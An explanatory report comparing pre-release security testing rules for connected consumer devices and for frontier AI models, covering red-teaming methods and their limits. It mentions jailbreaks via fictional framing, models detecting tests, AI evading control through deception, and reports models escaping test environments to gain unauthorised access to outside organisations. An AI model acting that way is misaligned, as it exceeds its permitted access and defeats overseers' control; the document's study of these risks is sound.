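# Security testing and assurance required before the release of consumer devices and AI models

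## What are security assurance, vulnerability assessment and red-teaming?

Security assurance is the process of producing evidence that a product is secure enough, and also the evidence itself. A maker can produce this evidence by documenting how engineers designed the product, scanning it for known weaknesses, or paying people to attack it. Governments increasingly require such work before a connected device goes on sale. Some have begun to ask for similar work from the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

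A connected baby monitor joins the home wifi and sends video through the maker's servers to an app on a parent's phone. A stranger who breaks into it can watch the child or use the camera to reach other devices on the home network. A frontier model that its developer offers through an app runs in the developer's data centre, so the user never holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone could break into an account and read private conversations, as with any app. The larger fear is that a user with no special access could use prompts to get the model to help with something dangerous.

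### From known flaws to open-ended search

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can use to make it do something its owner or maker did not intend. A baby monitor with the password "admin" has one, and so does a chat model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but explains it when the user rephrases the request as fiction. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a binding law on hardware and software products, also defines a narrower class, the "exploitable vulnerability", which an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. A flaw that anyone can reach over the internet probably falls within that class, while one that requires an hour alone with the device and a soldering iron may not.

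How much a weakness matters depends on who might use it. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. For the baby monitor, the list might include a voyeur, a burglar checking whether anyone is home, and a criminal who wants only the camera's internet connection. For AI systems, the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) adds attacks such as data poisoning, where someone plants malicious examples in the training data. A threat model is cheap to produce and guides all later testing, but it provides no evidence about the product itself, and the tests will also leave out any attacker nobody thought of.

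A vulnerability assessment is a systematic search for weaknesses, often against a list of known ones, and software does much of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the method in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. A scanner identifies the operating system and main programs on a machine, then looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. A scan of the baby monitor might show that the camera's web server is several versions out of date. Scanning is fast, but it finds only flaws that are in the database, and it often reports flaws that do not exist. It also rates each flaw separately, so it can miss a serious risk created by several low-risk flaws together, and NIST warns that this may leave the assessor "falsely confident". A clean result can also become outdated. Digital NSW, the New South Wales government's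 digital office, points out in *Test and verify security* that secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a product within an agreed scope. NIST divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers first agree the rules with management, then gather information and scan for likely weak points, then try to exploit them. After a partial success, they often return to discovery with new information. On the baby monitor, a tester might combine three flaws that a scanner could have rated as minor: the app leaks serial numbers, a serial number is enough to guess an account name, and the account name opens the video feed.

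A break-in during a penetration test proves that the product was open to attack, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the testers had limited time and skill and may have been barred from using some techniques. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares the test to a health check at the doctor's. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, from the software testers' community Ministry of Testing, makes a more useful comparison with a financial audit. The finance team tracks spending every day, and the outside auditor checks that the team's processes work. On that view, a penetration test should check a company's own process for finding flaws, not replace it.

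Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play an adversary, and it is the most open-ended way to search for weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes it from penetration testing because a red team starts with a model of the adversary and uses it to map weaknesses. In practice, the two overlap. For example, either a red team or penetration testers might ignore the baby monitor's software and phone the maker's support line, posing as a parent who has lost a password.

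The main advantage of red-teaming for AI models is that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, which a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) cannot do. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams can miss whole classes of risk, and results vary with the team's membership, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that human testers can use judgment to turn context into an attack but work through simple interfaces, whereas automated agents need detailed attack methods and can then work on any interface.

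### From war games to chatbots

Accounts differ on where the "red" in red-teaming comes from. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy of US forces in the Cold War.

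Military planners learned early that a red team is easy to ignore. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the US Defense Science Board, describes the war games that Japanese naval staff held in May 1942 to test their plan for Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and received a vague reply. Nobody prepared for that possibility, and it happened in the battle. The report's list of usual causes of red team failure includes teams "captured" by the bureaucracy and teams too far from the people making decisions.

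Computer security took up the practice when computers began to serve several users at once. On the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, one user's program could be in memory at the same time as another user's secrets. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes penetration studies by the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, and a 1972 report for the Air Force which found that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get round an existing system's controls. (Majumdar and colleagues date government red teams to the 1980s and tiger teams to the 1990s, which looks too late.) A Defense Department task force had already recognized in 1970 that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every set of conditions that might arise. Tiger teams could therefore prove that a system was insecure, but no number of failed attacks could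 prove that it was secure.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red-teaming to AI but left open what skills the work would need. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yet within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted what was at that point the largest AI red-teaming exercise. In October 2023, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its requirement that some developers report red-team results to the government. The core of the definition remains in NIST's glossary, under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

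This definition is loose. The flaws it covers include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as security holes, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, noted that the testing need not involve adversarial attack. A company can fairly call almost any organised testing red-teaming, so an outsider learns very little from the term alone. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests that testers should state what they tested, the threat model they used, the vulnerability they looked for and how they measured success.

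Majumdar and colleagues also object that AI red-teaming has become too narrow, because testers concentrate on the model and neglect the product and people around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the older computer-security practice, so that testers would also examine the parts that are not AI. For the frontier model in its app, those parts include the login page and the servers.

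### Capability tests and safeguard tests

AI developers use "red-teaming" for two kinds of testing. The first measures what a model can do, such as whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen if it didn't refuse. The second tests whether the model's safeguards work. These are the measures meant to prevent misuse of its abilities, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.

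A weak model may be fairly harmless even with flimsy safeguards, but a highly capable model is safe from misuse only while its safeguards work. Even good safeguards offer little protection once someone steals the weights, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters and account monitoring on the developer's servers. The Biden administration's definition of the models it was worried about likewise included those with dangerous abilities even if their developers had added safeguards.

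When testers coax a model into giving weapon instructions, they show that its safeguards failed, but not that it can help someone build a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming that stops at this point, because it doesn't test whether a person could act on the instructions, and red-team reports rarely compare what a person could do with the model and with a web search. Measuring the added danger would require comparing a group that uses the model with a group that has only ordinary tools.

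Clean results need care as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much they are worth. Suppose a model gives harmful output either on a share *p* of test prompts or on half that share, and testers run *n* prompts without seeing any harm. The weight of that result is the likelihood ratio

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

which is the chance of a clean sheet if the model is the worse one, divided by the chance if it is the better one. A ratio near 1 means the testers have learned almost nothing. With 520 prompts and *p* at one in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, so the clean sheet shifts the odds towards the better model nearly fourteenfold. At one in 1,000 the ratio is 0.77, which is hardly evidence at all. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts at one in 100 and, by the same formula, around 460,000 at one in 100,000. Clean sheets are thus good evidence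 about common harms and poor evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with fewer tests if their methods work on unsafe models and fail on safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence. The attack success rates that developers publish do not show which case applies. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which may not be true if the model detects the test.

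### Why governments stepped in

The most obvious security problem with devices was the password. Makers shipped cameras and routers with the same factory login on every unit, and many owners never changed it. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for devices that accepted logins, tried a short list of factory usernames and passwords, and added each device it got into to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. That October, attackers used the hijacked devices to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn's servers helped browsers find websites, and many people lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

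The owner of a hijacked camera had little reason to notice, since the camera kept working. The attack harmed Dyn and strangers trying to reach a website, so neither the buyer nor the maker had much reason to pay for prevention. Buyers also cannot judge security. A parent comparing two baby monitors can see the price and the picture quality, but not whether the software has known vulnerabilities or how long it will receive updates. A maker who spends money on security therefore loses sales to a cheaper rival.

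European Union legislators cited poor product security and poor information for users as reasons for the Cyber Resilience Act. They added that even an unimportant device can give an attacker a way into a larger system. Better labels would address only the information problem. Even a perfectly informed buyer gains almost nothing by paying extra for security that protects a stranger's website, and this is the main argument for minimum requirements on every product. Small makers also bear the cost of those requirements, so the legislators provided for a simplified documentation form to reduce it.

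The AI rules respond to different concerns. The Biden administration listed three in its order: models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, and models that evade human control through deception. The first two are forms of misuse, while the third is a danger from the model itself. Theft of a model's weights increases the risk of misuse because the thief gets the model's abilities without the safeguards. The UK government asks developers, in its voluntary code, to protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk.

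The argument about third parties also applies to AI, since the victims of an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model. The technical problem is less similar, because a hijacked baby monitor does something its maker never wanted, while a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network may be using the same skill that honest programmers pay for.

### What "release" means

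EU law calls the baby monitor's release "placing on the market", which it defines as the first time anyone supplies the product for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, whether for money or free. If the monitor needs the maker's cloud service to perform one of its functions, that service counts as part of the product, so the server software that lets a parent watch from work has to meet the requirements too. A maker may show a non-compliant prototype at a trade fair if a visible sign says that it does not comply and is not yet for sale.

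For the frontier model, release here means the day the developer opens the app to the public, although staff and selected customers may have used the model earlier. The developer keeps the weights and can still change the model or its filters, or withdraw the service, after release. The UK government recommends in its voluntary code that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing.

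## Which laws bind makers of consumer devices, and what must they show before sale?

A company that sells the same baby monitor in London, Paris and Los Angeles is legally bound by different requirements in each city. In London, it must supply a short statement that it has followed three rules. In Paris, it needs a technical file, a signed declaration and the CE mark, and from December 2027 it will also have to provide years of security updates. In Los Angeles, the monitor must have "reasonable" security features, but the company does not have to write anything down. The United States also has a voluntary security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which no product yet carries.

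### The UK: three duties out of thirteen

The British rules began as a voluntary code of practice for consumer devices, which the government published in October 2018. Its 13 guidelines ranged from getting rid of default passwords to making it easy for owners to delete their data. ETSI, a European standards body, developed them into a technical standard, EN 303 645, published in June 2020. The standard has the same 13 headings, each divided into provisions that a laboratory can test. It was also voluntary, and many makers had already ignored the code.

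Parliament made part of the standard compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which lets ministers set security requirements. They set the first three in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), which came into force on 29 April 2024. Every baby monitor must now either have its own password or make the owner choose one, and the maker can't simply number the passwords in sequence. The maker must also publish a way to report security problems and the earliest date on which it might stop providing security updates.

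The government prioritised these three in its 2018 code because they would bring the largest security benefits in the short term. They also suit almost any device and are easy to check. An inspector can read a support date on a website, but needs a laboratory and some judgement to check that a product "validates input data", another of the code's 13 headings. The government consulted in 2019 on requiring all 13, but decided to start with these three and add more later. It has not added any so far. Its two amendments in 2025 exempted some vehicles and accepted certain foreign labels.

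Only the password rule changes the device itself. The other two require the maker to publish information, and the regulations set no minimum length of support. A baby monitor that sends its video unencrypted and gets updates for only six months could meet all three duties. The consumer group Which? had campaigned for a law, and while the bill was before Parliament it argued for minimum support periods and for making online marketplaces responsible for insecure devices that other traders sell on their sites. Neither demand became law. The marketplace demand matters because the cheapest devices often come from overseas sellers, and a British regulator can hardly enforce the rules against them.

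Before the monitor goes on sale, the maker must prepare a statement of compliance. It identifies the product and the maker, gives the support period, and declares that, in the maker's opinion, it has met the requirements. Nobody outside the company has to check that opinion first. The statement must "accompany" the product, a word Parliament did not define. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the Act, tells businesses in its guidance, *Regulations*, to work out how to comply and accepts that the document could be digital. The maker must keep a copy for ten years or for the support period, whichever is longer.

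A maker that follows the standard's matching provisions counts as having met the legal duties. Under a December 2025 amendment, a current label from Japan's or Singapore's device security scheme can serve the same purpose.

The Act covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. It places duties on manufacturers, importers and retailers, and a firm that puts its own brand on someone else's product counts as the manufacturer. It excludes some products, including medical devices, smart meters and electric vehicle charge points. Laptops and tablets without a mobile connection are also excluded, unless the maker designed them only for children under 14. The Act does not cover devices made for offices and factories. According to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security*, the government plans a voluntary code for those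 devices and will consider regulation.

OPSS can order a company to fix a breach, stop selling a product or recall it. *The security rules every company selling connected devices must now follow*, from the business news site LondonLovesBusiness, gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows a further £20,000 for each day that a breach continues. OPSS promises to be "pragmatic and proportionate", so a first paperwork mistake is unlikely to lead to fines this large. The article also warns that many firms that rebrand other companies' devices have not noticed that the rules apply to them.

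### The EU: radio rules first

The European Union's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, which deals mainly with safety and interference, sets requirements that almost every wireless product must meet before sale. In 2022 the European Commission used the directive to introduce binding security requirements, which have applied since 1 August 2025. Internet-connected radio equipment must not harm the network. Equipment that handles personal data must protect the data, and equipment that can transfer money must guard against fraud. The data rule also covers childcare equipment that does not connect to the internet, so it can apply to a baby monitor that only sends sound to a handset.

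The maker must compile technical documentation, assess the product, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark to claim that the product complies with EU law. Following a harmonised standard makes this easier, because the authorities must then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. For the security rules, the standards are the EN 18031 series, which the Commission accepted only with restrictions. For example, the presumption does not hold if the owner can choose to use the device without a password. Each member state sets its own penalties.

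The Commission intends the Cyber Resilience Act to replace these radio rules in December 2027. The Act covers business and consumer products that connect directly or indirectly to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. According to Mondaq's *Client Alert* (2026), a guide for companies, software that people use purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act, although that boundary is unsettled. The Act also excludes products with their own sector rules, such as medical devices, cars and certified aviation products.

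### A baby monitor under the Cyber Resilience Act

Suppose a company plans to launch a baby monitor in January 2028. Article 13 of the Act requires a risk assessment that considers how parents will use the monitor, where it will operate, what needs protecting and how long people will keep it. The monitor will probably share a home network with other poorly secured devices, and the video of the child is what most needs protecting. The company uses the assessment to decide how to meet the Act's essential requirements, which include a ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If it decides that a requirement does not apply, it must justify that in writing. It must also use the assessment throughout design and production.

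The assessment goes into the technical documentation, a file the company must show the authorities if they ask. The file also describes the design, lists the software components, explains how the company handles vulnerabilities and why it chose its support period, and contains the test reports. The company must keep the file for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer.

Next the company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. Most makers can do this themselves. But the European Union put baby monitors in a stricter category, with smart locks and alarm systems, because a failure in these products could seriously harm the user's health, security or safety. A maker of baby monitors may still assess its own product if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise an outside body must assess it.

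The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product's compliance, and puts the CE mark on the monitor. The declaration must come with the product, either in full or as a short version with a web address. Importers and distributors must also verify compliance before they make the product available, as Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

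The company must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years after sale, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. It must tell buyers the month and year when support will end. The Act is much stricter here than the British law, which lets a maker choose any support period. A maker of baby monitors might well argue for a shorter period because children outgrow them, but many families pass a monitor on to a younger sibling or sell it, and the company would have to defend its estimate in the technical file.

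National governments can't add their own security requirements as a condition of sale, because the legislators wanted one set of rules for the whole EU market. A hospital or a ministry can still require stricter security for the products it buys.

### Start dates, old devices and free software

The Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The rules under which governments approve outside assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. Makers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The remaining duties, including the risk assessment and the five years of support, apply from 11 December 2027. A baby monitor that goes on sale today must therefore meet the radio rules, and its maker must report those vulnerabilities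 and incidents, but it does not yet need the file that the Act requires.

The December 2027 date applies to each unit supplied, not to the model, so a company still shipping a 2025 design in 2028 must comply. Units supplied before the date are exempt, apart from the reporting duty, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A software update could count as such a modification if it changes what the product is for or affects its compliance with the security requirements. Under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Mondaq, the manufacturer must be able to show that an update did neither. Because of the exemption, a parent who buys a monitor in November 2027 may use it for years without any right under the Act to security updates. The exemption spares makers from reworking products they have already sold, but it will leave millions of weak devices in homes long after the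 Act takes full effect.

The European Union exempted free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise, because volunteers write much of the code inside commercial products and could hardly produce a conformity file for each project. Charging for software counts as monetising it, and so can demanding users' personal data or accepting donations that exceed the project's costs with the intention of making a profit. Regular releases or financial support from a manufacturer do not by themselves make a project commercial. If the maker of the baby monitor builds a volunteer's code into its product, the maker, not the volunteer, is responsible for that code.

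The Act creates a third category, the open-source software steward, between volunteers and manufacturers. A steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that gives lasting support to a project intended for commercial use. From December 2027, stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They may not put the CE mark on the software, and the authorities can't fine them.

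National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They can order a company to withdraw or recall a product, and the top fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lesser breaches, such as giving an authority misleading information, carry lower maximum fines. British duties are much lighter, but the maximum fine for a large company is higher. A company with a turnover of one billion in the local currency could be fined up to £40 million in the UK and €25 million in the EU. Losing access to the EU market would probably worry most makers more than either fine.

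### The US: reasonable security and an unfinished label

No US federal law sets general security requirements for consumer devices, but California and Oregon have had such laws since January 2020. California requires makers to give a connected device reasonable security features that suit its nature, its function and the information it collects. If people can log in to the device from outside the home network, either a unique factory password or making the owner set a new one before first use counts as reasonable. Oregon's law is very similar but covers only devices for personal, family or household use.

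Neither California nor Oregon requires a risk assessment, a declaration or a promise of updates. A legal test of "reasonable" security can become stricter as attacks change, without new legislation. But a maker can't be sure before sale that it has done enough, and a court may not decide until after something has gone wrong. In California, only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can enforce the law, so the owner of a hacked device cannot sue under it, and the law sets no fine of its own. Oregon treats a breach as an unlawful trade practice, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation if it is wilful.

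The US Federal Communications Commission's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) set up a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for wireless consumer products. Qualifying products would carry the mark and a QR code linking to further information, such as how long the maker will provide security support.

The programme then stalled. UL Solutions, the testing company leading development of the standards, withdrew in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026) links its departure to concerns that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had raised about its ties to China. The FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected devices (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on the label's design, the renewal of certificates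 and checks on products already in the shops. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now leading the work, hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026).

That timetable is ambitious. The FCC is taking comments until 23 December, and Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) describes a second consultation to follow on the security controls and tests. Until the FCC settles those, makers can't know exactly what a baby monitor must do to earn the Cyber Trust Mark. Under the current proposal, makers would renew their certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the FCC is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed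 to children.

Makers also have a reason to avoid the Cyber Trust Mark. The FCC expects the label to help sales, but according to Legal 500, the agency declined to override state law or protect participants from lawsuits. A company that displays the mark makes a public claim about its security, which a customer's lawyer could quote after a break-in. California law reduces this risk somewhat. Legislators amended it in 2022 so that a device with a label based on NIST's criteria can count as compliant, and the Cyber Trust Mark may qualify once it launches.

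The FCC has one binding power before sale, though it depends more on who made a device than on how secure it is. Most wireless devices need FCC authorisation, and the agency refuses it to equipment from companies on its Covered List, which it considers a threat to national security. Mondaq's *FCC Seeks Comment On Proposals* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency imposed broad new duties on online marketplaces to restrict sales of unauthorised devices. Which? had wanted similar duties for insecure devices in Britain. The FCC also asked whether every applicant should have to list the hardware and software components in its device. Its stated aim is to find parts from suppliers on the Covered List, but the same information could help a maker find which of its products contain a newly discovered flaw.

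## Which laws bind developers of frontier AI models, and what must they show before release?

The European Union has the most demanding law for frontier models. Developers must test their most capable models for large-scale risks, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine those that don't. The laws in California and, from January 2027, New York mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot's public launch, although officials look mostly for forbidden content. None of these places has an equivalent of the CE mark for frontier models.

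### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and binds any developer that offers a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. According to the European Commission, a model can pose this risk because it is very capable or because it significantly affects the EU market for other reasons.

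In practice the dividing line is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the two thresholds. A model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that it also poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

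compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers in the model's weights and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the line.

Compute is useful as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it measures the effort put into training rather than the danger of the model, and as training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same compute. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets a developer above it argue that its model is an exception.

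The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The duties also cover models given away for free. An open licence can lift some documentation duties for ordinary models, but not for those with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

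### From training run to release day

Suppose a developer plans to launch an app with a new frontier model in March 2027. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, the developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because the model will cross the higher threshold, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will.

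Article 55(1) of the Act then imposes four further duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

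The first duty makes red-teaming mandatory, which neither California nor New York does. But the Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or what result is good enough to release the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of that detail. The code is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they comply with the law. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk.

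A developer that signs this chapter must produce two documents. The first is a framework covering all its frontier models, due within four weeks of the notification. The framework sets out tiers of risk, the abilities that would place a model in each tier, the safeguards the developer would then apply, and who in the company makes the decisions. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach a tier that none has reached yet. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a copy.

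The second document is a model report, which the developer must write before release. It describes the model, gives the results of the risk assessment and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state what would make that reasoning fail, such as a new way around the safeguards. The developer should give the AI Office the report by release day. The Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

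The maker of a baby monitor keeps its technical file and shows it to the authorities only if they ask, whereas a signatory sends its model report to the AI Office without being asked. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can release the app the day the report arrives. The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, but must justify that choice in writing.

### What signing the Code is worth

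Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it is still bound by the Act. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties, and there is no agreed template for this.

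A signatory gets less legal protection than a device maker that follows a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, states that the Code creates no presumption of compliance. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. The Commission must then take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine, according to *Article 101*, the European Commission's online text of the penalty rules. No harmonised standard for frontier models exists yet.

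### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties were binding from the start, but the Commission could not punish a breach during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to a model for its own evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that officials still prefer informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use the formal powers where those are not enough. It adds that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

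The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the substantive duties, to misleading answers and to refusals to give the Commission access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The percentage is slightly higher than under the Cyber Resilience Act.

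*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials investigating a developer, or independent experts they appoint, ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the source code and the weights. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record their activity. Otherwise, the developer could use them to see the test questions and train the model to answer them well.

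Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the breach to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total plus any time the case spends in court.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This power is the closest thing in the EU rules to a veto over a release. Officials need to know enough about the model in time to use it, however, and they may not receive the model report until release day.

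### The first requests for information

The Commission used the new powers within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late.) *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reported that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September and described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A request does not mean that the company has broken the law.

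The Commission sent two sets of requests, which some reports confused. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The other set, on safety and security, went to an undisclosed number of developers of advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked these developers how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, what access they give external evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice.

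A more serious case began with accidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner's configuration error had given Claude a real internet connection, and that it then exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services.

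In October the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for details. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

Any such case will raise the question of whether the Act applies before release. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it cannot apply to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower reading from a Commission official, that the rules do not apply during the test phase but begin to apply if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources describe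 another way the Act could apply, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The wording of Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because the duty to assess risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. The companies can answer that this duty covers only models already on the market. No court has ruled on the point. If the companies are right, the Act requires testing before release but does not cover what goes wrong during the tests, except perhaps through duties attached to models the companies have already released.

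### California: the developer writes its own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

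SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects, but it does not require any particular test. The subjects include assessing whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reviewing those assessments before release, using outside assessors and securing unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident with one of a few causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

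SB 53 can compel testing only indirectly, through developers' duty to follow the frameworks they write. A developer that commits to checking whether each new model could help with bioweapons breaks the law if it skips that check, but one that commits only to assessing such risks "as appropriate" can lawfully do much less. The law sets no minimum amount of assessment, although it would be hard to comply while doing none, because the framework must cover the subject.

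The rest of SB 53 requires disclosure. Before or when it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

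SB 53 covers models used only inside the company more clearly than the EU Act does. A large developer must address the risks of internal use in its framework and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months.

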